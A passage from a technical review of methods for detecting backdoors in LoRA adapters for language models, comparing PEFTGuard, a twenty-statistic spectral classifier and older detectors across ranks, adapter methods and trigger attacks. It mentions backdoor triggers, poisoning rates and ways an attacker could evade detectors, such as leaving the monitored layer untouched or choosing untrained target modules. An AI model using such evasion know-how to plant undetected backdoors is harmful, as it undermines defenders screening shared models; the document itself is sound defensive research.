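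Every run also used 40 labelled adapters to monitor training, so a defender following the same procedure would have to make at least 140 adapters rather than 100, plus some for a final test. A hub could still manage this if it only had to do it once per base model.

The training-size test used a collection on which the full classifier made no errors, so there was room to remove training examples. AG News with InsertSent, where the classifier still made errors after training on 360 adapters, would have been a harder test. The test also kept the trigger fixed. If a defender wants a classifier that recognizes many triggers, the number of examples needed per trigger matters less than the number of triggers, which this experiment did not vary.

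### Comparison with other detectors

Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with four older detectors, all of which run the suspect model. MNTD is Xu and colleagues' query-based meta-classifier. PICCOLO uses optimization to find words likely to be in a trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them. T-Miner trains a text generator to produce the trigger. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced AttenTD for sentiment classifiers. AttenTD tries a long list of words and monitors the model's attention.

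The sentiment test used RoBERTa adapters trained on IMDB with the InsertSent attack. The instruction-following test used Llama-2-7B adapters trained on toxic-backdoors-hard. Sun and colleagues ran only MNTD in that test because they considered the other three methods unsuitable for a model that generates free text.

| Detector | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: AUC | Instructions: accuracy | Instructions: AUC |
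|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | 99% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
| MNTD | 88% | 0.937 | 51% | 0.510 |
| PICCOLO | 76% | 0.890 | not run | not run |
| AttenTD | 50% | 0.606 | not run | not run |
| T-Miner | 50% | 0.500 | not run | not run |

The 99% for PEFTGuard is evidently its best run, since Sun and colleagues say they compare each method's best result, and PEFTGuard's average on the same RoBERTa adapters is 98.33%. The difference has little effect on the ranking.

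The comparison with T-Miner and AttenTD favours PEFTGuard, which was trained on several hundred adapters with the same trigger it was tested on. T-Miner and AttenTD do not learn from labelled backdoored models. They receive one suspect model and have to find the trigger themselves, which is harder and closer to the problem a defender faces.

The test also happened to use a trigger that both are poorly suited to finding. For T-Miner, Azizi and colleagues assume that an attacker will use a trigger of one to four words, but the InsertSent sentence has ten. T-Miner's generator learns to alter random strings of words so that the model being tested changes its answer, with a penalty that pushes the generator towards using the same alteration every time. T-Miner keeps the alterations that work on at least 60% of the strings, and flags the model if any of them looks like an outlier in the last hidden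 layer. Azizi and colleagues developed the method mostly on LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, and on one small transformer.

AttenTD has a similar problem. Lyu and colleagues noticed that a trigger word often draws a model's attention regardless of the surrounding text. Among their IMDB models, 86% of the backdoored ones and 1% of the clean ones had attention heads that normally focus on punctuation and similar markers but switched to the trigger when it appeared. To find an unknown trigger, AttenTD inserts 5,486 neutral words one at a time into clean sentences and keeps those that change the model's prediction on 90% of them. It also combines the five most effective words into phrases. If the trigger is a ten-word sentence and none of its words activates the backdoor alone, the search may miss it. AttenTD would then label every adapter benign, which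 gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test set.

Both detectors had done very well on models made by their own developers. The record across three research groups is striking:

| Detector | Accuracy on its developers' own models | Accuracy on other groups' models |
|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | 98.75% | 54–67% (Lyu and colleagues), 50% (Sun and colleagues) |
| AttenTD | 94–97% | 50% (Sun and colleagues) |

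Detectors sometimes had a specific advantage on their developers' own test models. Lyu and colleagues took the word and phrase triggers for their test models from a published list of neutral words, and the candidates that AttenTD tries appear to come from the same list. PEFTGuard's 99% was also measured on its developers' own models. The fall in the other two detectors' accuracy is a reason to expect a lower figure on adapters from elsewhere, but we can't infer from it how much lower.

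MNTD is the fairest comparison for PEFTGuard because it also learns from labelled examples. On the sentiment task, MNTD misclassified 12% of adapters and PEFTGuard's best run misclassified 1%. If both trained on the same adapters, that gap is decent evidence that the weights contain information a few queries miss. But MNTD may have had too little data, since Xu and colleagues trained it on about ten times as many models per task as the 400 in a PADBench collection.

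PEFTGuard reached 100% accuracy on instruction following, but the only baseline there was MNTD, which failed. A simpler classifier trained on the same weights would have been a more informative baseline, since it would have shown how much of the accuracy comes from PEFTGuard's design and how much from having labelled adapters with the right trigger.

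## A simple classifier on spectral statistics

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each adapter to twenty numbers and classify it with logistic regression, which learns one weight per number plus a constant. Sixteen come from the singular values of the LoRA updates, which is why the method is called spectral. The other four describe how the entries of the updates are distributed.

The method relies on a guess that a backdoor might need only one strong direction in the weight update, while an ordinary skill needs many, because a backdoor usually links one trigger to one response. If that link dominates the update, the largest singular value should be much larger than the rest.

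Earlier research only indirectly supports the idea that a trigger rule dominates the update. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite a paper on a different problem. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, by Luong and Chen, examines why training a LoRA adapter on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor already in the base model. The case for the detector therefore depends almost entirely on its own test results.

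### Five statistics for each update

The detector uses the query, key, value and output updates from a single layer. For each update, it uses the same QR factorization as Pitzalis and colleagues' detector to compute a core matrix, R_b R_aᵀ, which has the same nonzero singular values as the full update ΔW. At rank 16, the core has only 256 entries.

With the singular values in descending order, σ₁ to σᵣ, the first four statistics are:

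- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), which measures the overall size of the update
- the share of the largest singular value, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
- the entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ), which is higher when the singular values are more equal

(The actual formulas also include a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero.)

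Take two rank-2 updates whose singular values both add up to 10:

| Singular values | Largest | Frobenius norm | Share of the largest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 9 | 9.06 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The entropy in the first row is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.325, using natural logarithms. If the guess is right, backdoored adapters should look more like the first row and benign ones more like the second.

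The fifth statistic is the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW:

K = mean of (x − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (x − x̄)²]²

Here x runs over all the entries and x̄ is their mean. Normally distributed entries have a kurtosis of 3, and a few entries much larger than the rest raise it.

Kurtosis can differ between updates with identical singular values. Consider a 4 × 4 update with one entry of 4 and fifteen zeros, and another whose entries are all 1 or −1 in alternating columns. Both have 4 as their only nonzero singular value, so their first four statistics are the same, but the first has a kurtosis of 14.1 and the second 1. The detector therefore has to build the full ΔW to compute kurtosis, and using the small core saves only part of the computation.

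All five statistics depend only on the product BA, so any pair of B and A with the same product gives the same values. The share, the entropy and the kurtosis also stay the same when the whole update is multiplied by a constant, so the scaling factor α/r, which PEFTGuard's tensor omits, does not affect them. The other two statistics change with scale.

Rank still matters, because the entropy can't exceed log r. The maximum is 2.08 at rank 8, 2.77 at rank 16 and 3.47 at rank 32, so a benign rank-32 adapter could have an entropy that no rank-16 adapter can reach.

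### From twenty numbers to a verdict

Five statistics for each of four projections make twenty numbers, always in the same order. The detector standardizes each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training adapters. The score is then

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of standardized numbers, w is the list of learned weights and b is the constant. The detector flags the adapter if s is at least the threshold τ.

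Several statistics together can distinguish backdoored updates from benign ones even when each is weak on its own. Suppose three updates have singular values of 5 and 5, 9 and 1, and 10 and 10, and only the second is backdoored. No single threshold on the largest singular value separates it from the other two, because 9 lies between 5 and 10, and no single threshold on the norm does either, because 9.06 lies between 7.07 and 14.14. But the largest singular value minus 0.8 times the norm is 1.8 for the backdoored update and negative for both benign ones. Logistic regression can learn coefficients like these from labelled examples.

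To set the threshold, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues randomly put aside a fifth of the labelled adapters as a validation set. If every poisoned adapter in this set scores higher than every benign one, they place the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap:

τ = highest benign score + ¼ × (lowest poisoned score − highest benign score)

If the highest benign score were 0.2 and the lowest poisoned score were 0.8, for example, the threshold would be 0.35. Placing the threshold closer to the benign scores makes the detector less likely to miss a backdoor but more likely to flag a benign adapter. If the two groups overlap, the threshold is instead the value that maximizes the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

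This procedure sets the threshold before the detector scores any test adapter, so the resulting accuracy is a fairer estimate of performance in use than the accuracy Pitzalis and colleagues report.

### The test on three base models

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and fitted a separate detector for each model. The adapter collections have the same composition for all three models. The training and validation examples both come from the calibration adapters.

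| Set | Adapters per base model | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, calibration | 400 | 50 from each of eight datasets |
| Poisoned, calibration | 100 | 50 for each of two triggers |
| Benign, test | 50 | 12 or 13 from each of four datasets |
| Poisoned, test | 50 | 25 for each of the same two triggers |

The two triggers are the rare string "cf", which is also on the RIPPLES list in PADBench, and the phrase "Important update:". The poisoning rate is 1%, 3% or 5%. Every adapter has rank 16. The test adapters were trained with different seeds than the calibration adapters.

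All three detectors made no errors on 300 test adapters, and each had an AUC of 1.00. The validation scores had separated cleanly for all three models, and the thresholds chosen from them were 0.417 for Qwen, 0.389 for Llama and 0.377 for Gemma.

This is a strong result for a classifier with 21 learned parameters, and it includes adapters with a poisoning rate of 1%, a fifth of the rate in PADBench. But with only 50 benign test adapters per model, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of benign adapters would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of them.

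The test is also easier than the abstract suggests. The abstract says the test adapters cover instruction following, reasoning, question answering, code and classification, but the benign ones were trained only on Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and SQuAD-v2 (question answering). The calibration set also includes adapters for programming and for classifying film reviews, but the test set has no benign adapters of either kind, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag them.

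As in most of PADBench, the test uses the same triggers as calibration. With two triggers in one collection, the detector had to learn something that works for both, but it was not tested on a new trigger.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not name the datasets used to train the poisoned adapters or report attack success rates. As in Lelle's experiments, some of the adapters trained on the fewest poisoned examples may not have a working backdoor.

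### Which statistics carry the signal

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested how informative each statistic is alone by using it to rank the calibration adapters and computing the AUC. They took the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, because backdoored adapters might have higher values of a statistic for one base model and lower values for another. They then averaged the result over the four projections.

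| Statistic | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.786 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.823 |
| Largest singular value | 0.651 | 0.639 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.570 |

Taking the larger value keeps every score at or above 0.5. With 100 poisoned and 400 benign adapters, a useless statistic would score about 0.53 on average, so the norm's 0.570 on Gemma is close to chance.

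The two measures of size are the weakest statistics for all three models. The share, the entropy and the kurtosis, which describe the shape of the update, do much better. The best single statistic differs by model. On Llama it is kurtosis, which nearly separates the groups by itself, at 0.979. Kurtosis isn't a spectral statistic, because it depends on the individual entries of the update, so the guess about concentrated singular values explains only part of the detector's success on Llama.

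The table also doesn't show whether that guess holds for Qwen and Gemma, because it omits the direction of each difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues write that poisoned adapters have more concentrated singular values and lower entropy, but also that the direction that indicates poisoning can flip between models. A defender therefore couldn't just flag every adapter with unusually low entropy, and would need labelled adapters for each base model to learn which direction indicates poisoning.

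Other work agrees that shape matters more than size. When Pitzalis and colleagues measured how much each kind of statistic contributed to their own detector's scores, concentration, kurtosis, entropy and two estimates of effective rank accounted for most of the total. Individual singular values and norms generally contributed less. (Their kurtosis is that of the singular values, not of the entries.)

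Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found a similar pattern in adapters without backdoors. Paul trained two groups of adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on reversed human preferences, keeping all other training settings the same. One group learned to prefer the more harmful of two answers, and the other the less helpful one. In a preliminary test with six adapters, shape statistics such as entropy separated the groups perfectly. Norms gave an AUC of 0.275, and at equal training length the two groups had identical norms.

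Paul's result also makes the backdoor detector's results harder to interpret. None of these adapters had a trigger, yet their spectral statistics revealed what they had been trained to do. An unusual spectrum could therefore reflect an unusual training goal, with or without a backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also compared the four projections by averaging the absolute values of the learned weights for each. For Qwen, the value projection had the largest average, 0.508. For Llama, the detector relied on the query, output and key projections, and for Gemma it relied mostly on query and value. These averages are a rough guide because several of the statistics are closely related. For example, when the share of the largest singular value rises, the entropy usually falls. Logistic regression can divide the weight between two such statistics in many ways that give almost the same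 scores.

### The choice of layer and rank

The adapters in the main test were trained at layer 21 and appear to change no other layer, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues refer to "the finetuned layer" and treat the rest as not fine-tuned. At rank 16, such an adapter for Llama-3.2-3B has 327,680 trained parameters. Everything it learned, including any backdoor, must be in the four updates the detector measures. An ordinary adapter spreads its changes over all 28 layers, so layer 21 would contain only a small part of them.

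Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose the layer and rank by training adapters at several settings and measuring how well the benign and poisoned ones separated. They averaged four measures: the AUC and accuracy of a simple classifier, the divergence between the two groups' distributions, and a spectral measure of the updates. Before averaging, they rescaled each measure so that the worst setting tested scored 0 and the best scored 1.

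| Layer | Rank | Separability score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 8 | 0.61 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.79 |
| 21 | 32 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 16 | 0.74 |

The choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of rank, at least between ranks 8 and 32. All four measures favoured late layers.

These scores are relative, not accuracies. If the AUCs at three settings were 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, rescaling would turn them into 0, 0.5 and 1. The 0.07 at layer 9 means this setting was among the worst on all four measures, but detection there could still work. The sweep also does not include the accuracy of the twenty-number detector at any other layer.

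Layer 21 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-3B but a little past the middle of Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. The detector made no errors on either model, so the exact depth may not be critical.

Because the detector uses only layer 21, an attacker can easily evade it with an adapter that leaves that layer unchanged. All the updates there are then zero, so the detector has nothing to measure. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not try to evade the detector. They suggest that one who did could use a training penalty to spread the malicious change over more directions or projections. They expect this to trade off stealth against backdoor strength, but they did not test it.

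### The first version and its results on PADBench

The method changed considerably after the first version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which tested it only on Llama-3.2-3B, with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Detection accuracy was 97%, with less than 2% false positives. Because four fifths of these adapters were clean, a detector that flagged nothing would have been 80% accurate.

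The first detector merged the attention projections before computing its statistics, so it had five numbers per adapter instead of twenty. Keeping the projections separate prevents a difference in one of them from being averaged away. That may be why accuracy rose from 97% to 100%, but the current version does not test the five-number and twenty-number detectors on the same adapters.

Pitzalis and colleagues tested the five-number form on PADBench's AG News adapters for Llama-2-7B. Even when the attack was the same in training and testing, it performed poorly:

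| Attack | Five-number detector, AUC | PEFTGuard, AUC | Pitzalis and colleagues' detector, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | 0.452 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Syntactic | 0.413 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| StyleBkd | 0.640 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These adapters contain a signal, since the other two detectors found it. Spectral statistics can capture it, because Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector uses only these statistics. But that detector computes sixteen of them for every attention head in every layer, or 49,152 numbers per adapter.

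The five-number form of the classifier probably discards too much information. It uses only one layer, while the AG News adapters change all 32 layers of the model. Like T-Miner and AttenTD, it did well on its developers' adapters but scored close to chance on another group's.

The twenty-number detector might do better, but Pitzalis and colleagues did not test it. It could not run on these adapters unchanged, because ten of its twenty inputs come from key and output updates, which these adapters lack.

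### Twenty numbers against a billion

For a Llama-2-7B adapter, PEFTGuard's network takes in 1.07 billion numbers, while the small detector takes in twenty. Unlike PEFTGuard, the small detector needs no extra step when the projections have different shapes, because it uses five statistics per update regardless of shape.

In Pitzalis and colleagues' comparison, the five-number form took 1.45 minutes to prepare its inputs and train, while PEFTGuard used the full 24 hours allowed. The five-number form checked the test adapters in 40 seconds, compared with about 73 minutes for PEFTGuard. The twenty-number form requires more computation, but it should still need far less than PEFTGuard.

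Most of the effort in covering a new base model goes into making labelled adapters, and the small detector does not clearly reduce that effort. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 calibration adapters per model, about as many as a typical PADBench collection contains. A classifier with 21 parameters might well need fewer, but they did not test this.

The accuracies don't show which detector is better. PEFTGuard made a few errors on PADBench and the twenty-number detector made none on its own adapters, but the two sets of adapters differ in base model, rank, triggers, poisoning rate and number of layers changed. Neither group ran both detectors on the same adapters. PEFTGuard might also score 100% on the second set, where everything an adapter learned is in a single layer.

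## Transfer to unseen ranks, adapter methods, target modules and attacks

PEFTGuard's held-out tests only used adapters made the same way as its training adapters. An attacker can choose any rank, adapter method, target modules and trigger, so Sun and colleagues also tested zero-shot transfer by training a classifier on one kind of adapter and applying it to another without retraining. All these tests used Llama-2-7B.

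PEFTGuard handled new ranks and most new adapter methods well. It did badly on new attacks until Sun and colleagues changed how they trained it. They did not test transfer to new target modules, although a reader could easily mistake one of their tables for such a test.

### Ranks

For the rank test, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on rank-256 LoRA adapters from toxic-backdoors-hard and tested it on eight small collections from the same dataset, each with a different rank.

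| Rank | Detection accuracy | AUC | Attack success rate of the backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.67% | 1.000 | 58.5% |
| 16 | 100.00% | 1.000 | 70.7% |
| 32 | 99.33% | 1.000 | 73.9% |
| 64 | 100.00% | 1.000 | 81.6% |
| 128 | 98.67% | 0.998 | 73.4% |
| 256 (training) | 100.00% | 1.000 | 92.6% |
| 512 | 98.99% | 0.999 | 84.6% |
| 1,024 | 98.67% | 0.995 | 83.3% |
| 2,048 | 96.00% | 0.995 | 81.4% |

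Across three classifier runs, about 29 of 2,400 classifications of adapters with unseen ranks were wrong. The classifier found nearly all of the backdoors at rank 8, even though they were much weaker than those in training.

The test is possible because PEFTGuard uses the product BA, which has the same shape at every rank. The product also explains why low ranks should be fairly easy. If b₁ to bᵣ are the columns of B and a₁ to aᵣ are the rows of A, then

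BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ

Adding 248 columns of zeros to B and any 248 rows to A turns a rank-8 pair into a rank-256 pair with the same product, so a rank-256 adapter can represent every rank-8 update. Accuracy was lowest at rank 2,048, where an update can vary in far more directions than any update the classifier trained on. But the classifier did about as well at ranks 512 and 1,024, which are also outside the training range, as it did at rank 128.

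The results suggest that poisoning leaves much the same pattern in low-rank and high-rank updates, at least for this trigger and dataset. A common shape does not guarantee transfer, because the pattern could still have varied with rank. Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector also transferred well across ranks, with transfer again weakest at rank 2,048.

This means a defender would not have to retrain a classifier trained on rank-256 adapters just because most uploaders use a lower rank. The median rank in Kliukovkin's census of public adapters was 16.

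### Adapter methods

Sun and colleagues applied a classifier trained on LoRA adapters to four other methods, again with toxic-backdoors-hard.

| Method | Rank | Detection accuracy | AUC | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (training) | 256 | 100.00% | 1.000 | 92.6% |
| QLoRA | 256 | 100.00% | 1.000 | 79.6% |
| DoRA | 256 | 99.33% | 1.000 | 78.7% |
| LoRA+ | 8 | 99.00% | 1.000 | 64.4% |
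| AdaLoRA | 8 | 50.00% | 0.000 | 11.2% |

The LoRA classifier performed almost as well on QLoRA, DoRA and LoRA+ adapters as on LoRA adapters. On DoRA, it did slightly better than the classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained on DoRA adapters. Those classifiers averaged 98.00% over three runs, but one unusually weak run lowered that average.

These three methods are closely related to LoRA and still train an ordinary pair of matrices, B and A. AdaLoRA differs more from LoRA because it uses three matrices per update and its rank changes.

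### The reversed ranking on AdaLoRA

The AUC of 0.000 is much stranger than the 50% accuracy, because it means that every benign AdaLoRA adapter scored higher than every backdoored one in all three classifier runs.

The classifier separates the two AdaLoRA groups completely but in the wrong direction, so reversing its scores would give an AUC of 1.000. Scores with no information about AdaLoRA backdoors would have given an AUC near 0.5. With 50 adapters in each group, a random ordering would be perfectly reversed about once in 10²⁹ tries.

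The classifier must have given every AdaLoRA adapter the same label, because its accuracy was exactly 50%. The backdoored adapters all scored below the benign ones, so a threshold between the two groups would get every adapter wrong, and a threshold inside either group would give an accuracy between 0% and 50%. Only a threshold below or above all the scores gives exactly 50%. Swapping the labels would therefore leave the accuracy at 50%. A defender would have to reverse the scores and also find a new threshold.

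Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank may lead to a different backdoor pattern. This could be right, but it doesn't explain the reversal, because a different pattern could just as well have produced an AUC of 0.5. They also did not isolate the changing rank from the AdaLoRA collection's other unusual features.

One of those is its low rank of 8, but rank alone can't be the cause. At the same rank, the classifier correctly labelled 99% of the LoRA+ adapters and 98.67% of the ordinary LoRA adapters.

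The backdoors are also very weak, with the payload appearing on only 11.2% of triggered inputs on average. If this made backdoored and benign adapters more alike, the AUC should move towards 0.5, not 0. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters also made no errors on them, so the weights of the two groups do differ clearly.

The remaining possible causes are the changing rank, the three-matrix form, or some other feature of how AdaLoRA trains. Training AdaLoRA adapters at a fixed rank would help separate these, because if the reversal remained, the changing rank could not be its cause.

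The reversal also appeared in Z-PEFT, Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector. They reported an AUC of 0.26 on unseen AdaLoRA adapters, which is well below chance. Z-PEFT had been trained on all four of the other methods, including LoRA+ adapters of rank 8, so training on more methods and some low-rank examples was evidently not enough to prevent the reversal.

When Pitzalis and colleagues included labelled AdaLoRA examples in training, Z-PEFT ranked the held-out AdaLoRA adapters perfectly. They found that the detector relied especially on stable rank for these adapters. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, so it is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and rises as the others grow relative to the largest. The detector's reliance on it fits the idea that AdaLoRA's way of allocating rank changes the signature, but doesn't explain why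 stable rank differs.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reported that the direction that indicates poisoning can similarly flip between base models. A defender can recognize an AdaLoRA file by its third matrix and use a classifier trained for that method. But if an adapter method has no labelled examples yet, the defender can't tell in advance whether the classifier's scores will be reversed.

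### Target modules

Sun and colleagues also varied the target modules. They lowered the rank as the number of projections rose, so that every adapter had about 134 million trained numbers. (They write that these adapters learned from toxic-backdoors-alpaca, but their inventory lists them under toxic-backdoors-hard.)

| Projections changed | Rank | Sheets in the tensor | Detection accuracy | Other configurations with the same shape |
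|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 512 | 32 | 100% | Key; value |
| Key | 512 | 32 | 100% | Query; value |
| Value | 512 | 32 | 100% | Query; key |
| Query and key | 256 | 64 | 100% | Query and value |
| Query and value | 256 | 64 | 100% | Query and key |
| Query, key, value and output | 128 | 128 | 100% | None |

The AUC was 1.000 in every row, with a separate classifier for each row trained and tested on adapters that change the same projections. The results show that a defender can build a detector for any of these six configurations, but not that a detector built for one works on another. An attacker's obvious way to evade detection is to choose modules that the detector never trained on.

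There are 30 ways to train on one of these configurations and test on a different one. In eight of them, the input shapes match, so the classifier could be tested without changes. A classifier trained on query updates could take key or value updates, because all three give a tensor of 32 sheets, and a classifier trained on query and key updates could take query and value updates. Sun and colleagues report none of these eight tests. The classifiers might not transfer, because they would receive, for example, key updates in positions that held query updates during training.

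The other 22 need an extra step. To give a query-only adapter to a query-and-value classifier, the defender could fill the value sheets with zeros. This is accurate, because the adapter's value updates are zero, but the classifier would never have trained on such an input. To give the same classifier an adapter that changes four projections, the defender could pass on only the query and value updates. The classifier would miss anything in the key and output updates, and the remaining updates might differ from those it trained on, since they contain only part of what the adapter learned.

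Pitzalis and colleagues say their evaluation leaves other target modules open. They describe PADBench as supplying only query and value weights. Neither group tested adapters that change the feed-forward matrices.

### Attacks

New attacks matter most to a defender, because the attacker picks the trigger and keeps it secret. Sun and colleagues trained one classifier on each of the four AG News attacks and tested it on all four. Each cell lists detection accuracy, then AUC.

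| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 98.33% / 0.996 | 54.33% / 0.851 | 54.33% / 0.892 | 64.33% / 0.965 |
| RIPPLES | 50.00% / 0.670 | 100.00% / 1.000 | 50.00% / 0.722 | 50.00% / 0.662 |
| Syntactic | 61.33% / 0.845 | 56.67% / 0.828 | 99.33% / 0.998 | 95.33% / 0.986 |
| StyleBkd | 50.00% / 0.718 | 50.00% / 0.795 | 50.00% / 0.849 | 100.00% / 1.000 |

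When the training and test attacks differ, accuracy averages about 57% across the twelve pairs. It is below 65% for every pair except training on Syntactic and testing on StyleBkd.

Most of the errors are probably missed backdoors. The four collections share their benign adapters, and the classifiers trained on RIPPLES and StyleBkd made no errors when tested on the attack they were trained on. If the transfer tests used the same benign adapters, those classifiers labelled them correctly again, so an accuracy of 50% means they missed every backdoored adapter. An average accuracy of 57% would then correspond to catching about one backdoored adapter in seven.

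The AUCs are much better than the accuracies. They range from 0.662 to 0.986 and average 0.815, so backdoored adapters tended to score higher than benign ones, even with an unfamiliar trigger. The low accuracies must be partly due to a badly placed threshold.

How large a part? An AUC does not determine the best possible accuracy, but we can estimate it by assuming that the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. For a test with equal numbers of benign and backdoored adapters, the best accuracy is then

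Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the classifier trained on InsertSent and tested on StyleBkd, an AUC of 0.965 gives about 90%. The actual accuracy was 64.33%, so that failure is mostly a misplaced threshold. For the classifier trained on RIPPLES and tested on StyleBkd, an AUC of 0.662 gives only about 62%. No threshold could have rescued it, because the ranking itself was weak.

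Perfect thresholds would have raised average accuracy over all twelve cells from 57% to about 75%, by this estimate. The remaining errors come from weak ranking. A defender could not set those thresholds in practice, because doing so requires labelled examples of the new attack.

It's hard to predict whether a classifier trained on one attack will detect another. Syntactic and StyleBkd both rewrite the whole text. The classifier trained on Syntactic did well on StyleBkd, but the one trained on StyleBkd scored 50% on Syntactic. RIPPLES and InsertSent both insert a fixed string, but the classifier trained on RIPPLES had an AUC of just 0.670 on InsertSent.

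Pitzalis and colleagues ran the same twelve tests with Z-PEFT and compared the results with PEFTGuard's published AUCs. These are the averages for each training attack over the three attacks it did not include:

| Trained on | PEFTGuard, mean AUC | Z-PEFT, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.903 | 0.876 |
| RIPPLES | 0.685 | 0.858 |
| Syntactic | 0.886 | 0.813 |
| StyleBkd | 0.787 | 0.940 |
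| All four | 0.815 | 0.872 |

(Their table seems to print PEFTGuard's results with the training and test attacks swapped. The averages above follow Sun and colleagues' labels.)

Pitzalis and colleagues argued that spectral statistics would make it harder for a classifier to learn patterns specific to one trigger. Z-PEFT's higher average weakly supports this, but Z-PEFT did not do better on every transfer. After training on Syntactic, it reached 0.601 on RIPPLES, compared with PEFTGuard's 0.828. A few spectral statistics are also not enough by themselves, since the five-number detector from *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* averaged 0.479 on the same transfers, about chance.

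Even these tests are easier than real screening, because all four attacks use the same base model, dataset, rank and payload and differ only in the trigger.

### Contrastive training and averaging

Sun and colleagues improved transfer to new attacks by training on three attacks at once, using a different training objective, and averaging the weights of three trained classifiers.

An ordinary classifier only has to put each adapter on the correct side of a boundary. With three attacks in training, it can do that by learning three unrelated patterns, none of which need appear in a fourth attack. Supervised contrastive learning is meant to discourage this. The network turns each adapter i into a vector zᵢ, and the objective rewards it for giving similar vectors to adapters with the same label:

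Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p / t) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(zᵢ·z_a / t) ]

P is the set of other adapters in the batch with the same label as i, the sum in the denominator covers every adapter in the batch except i, and t is a constant. Suppose t is 0.5 and the batch contains one other adapter with the same label and two with the opposite label. If the similarity zᵢ·z is 0.8 for the adapter with the same label and 0.2 for the other two, the loss is 0.47. If all three similarities are 0.2, the loss is 1.10.

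Adapters with an InsertSent, RIPPLES or Syntactic backdoor all have the label "backdoored", so the network gets a low loss only by giving them similar vectors. Features that identify one trigger keep the vectors apart and raise the loss, so training should favor features that all three attacks share.

Sun and colleagues train three classifiers on the same data and average their weights, not their scores. This can cancel some of the random variation between training runs, but only if corresponding neurons have similar functions in all three networks. They usually don't when the networks start from different random weights. Sun and colleagues do not state whether their three classifiers had the same starting weights.

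| Unseen attack | Best accuracy after training on one other attack | Accuracy with the new method | AUC with the new method | Accuracy on the three known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleBkd | 95.33% | 95% | 0.989 | 95% |
| Syntactic | 54.33% | 91% | 0.993 | 100% |
| RIPPLES | 56.67% | 90% | 0.946 | 94% |
| InsertSent | 61.33% | 93% | 0.922 | 93% |

The new method greatly improved detection of three of the four attacks. On StyleBkd, it did no better than a classifier trained on Syntactic, which already detected that attack easily. However, accuracy on known attacks fell to between 93% and 95% in three of the four cases, whereas classifiers trained on a single attack had scored at least 98% on that attack.

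Sun and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They did this only with Syntactic as the unseen attack, because it had been the hardest to transfer to.

| Training attacks | Contrastive objective | Classifiers averaged | Accuracy on Syntactic | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent, RIPPLES | Yes | 3 | 50% | 0.815 |
| RIPPLES, StyleBkd | Yes | 3 | 57% | 0.971 |
| InsertSent, StyleBkd | Yes | 3 | 59% | 0.973 |
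| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | Yes | None | 68% | 0.972 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | No | 3 | 74% | 0.936 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | Yes | 2 | 85% | 0.988 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | Yes | 3 | 91% | 0.993 |

The contrastive objective and the averaging both help, and neither gets close to 91% accuracy without the other. They mainly improve where the scores fall relative to the threshold. Averaging three classifiers raised accuracy from 68% to 91%, but it raised the AUC only from 0.972 to 0.993 because the ranking was already good.

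Good ranking on an unseen attack seems to depend on including a suitable attack in training. Training on either pair of attacks that included StyleBkd gave an AUC of about 0.97 on Syntactic, while training on InsertSent and RIPPLES gave 0.815. Adding an attack to the training set doesn't always help, since InsertSent alone, with ordinary training, gave 0.892.

Sun and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained on all three attacks without the contrastive objective or averaging, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from more varied training data.

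### Shared benign adapters and choices made on the test attack

Several features of these tests could make the cross-attack results look better than they should.

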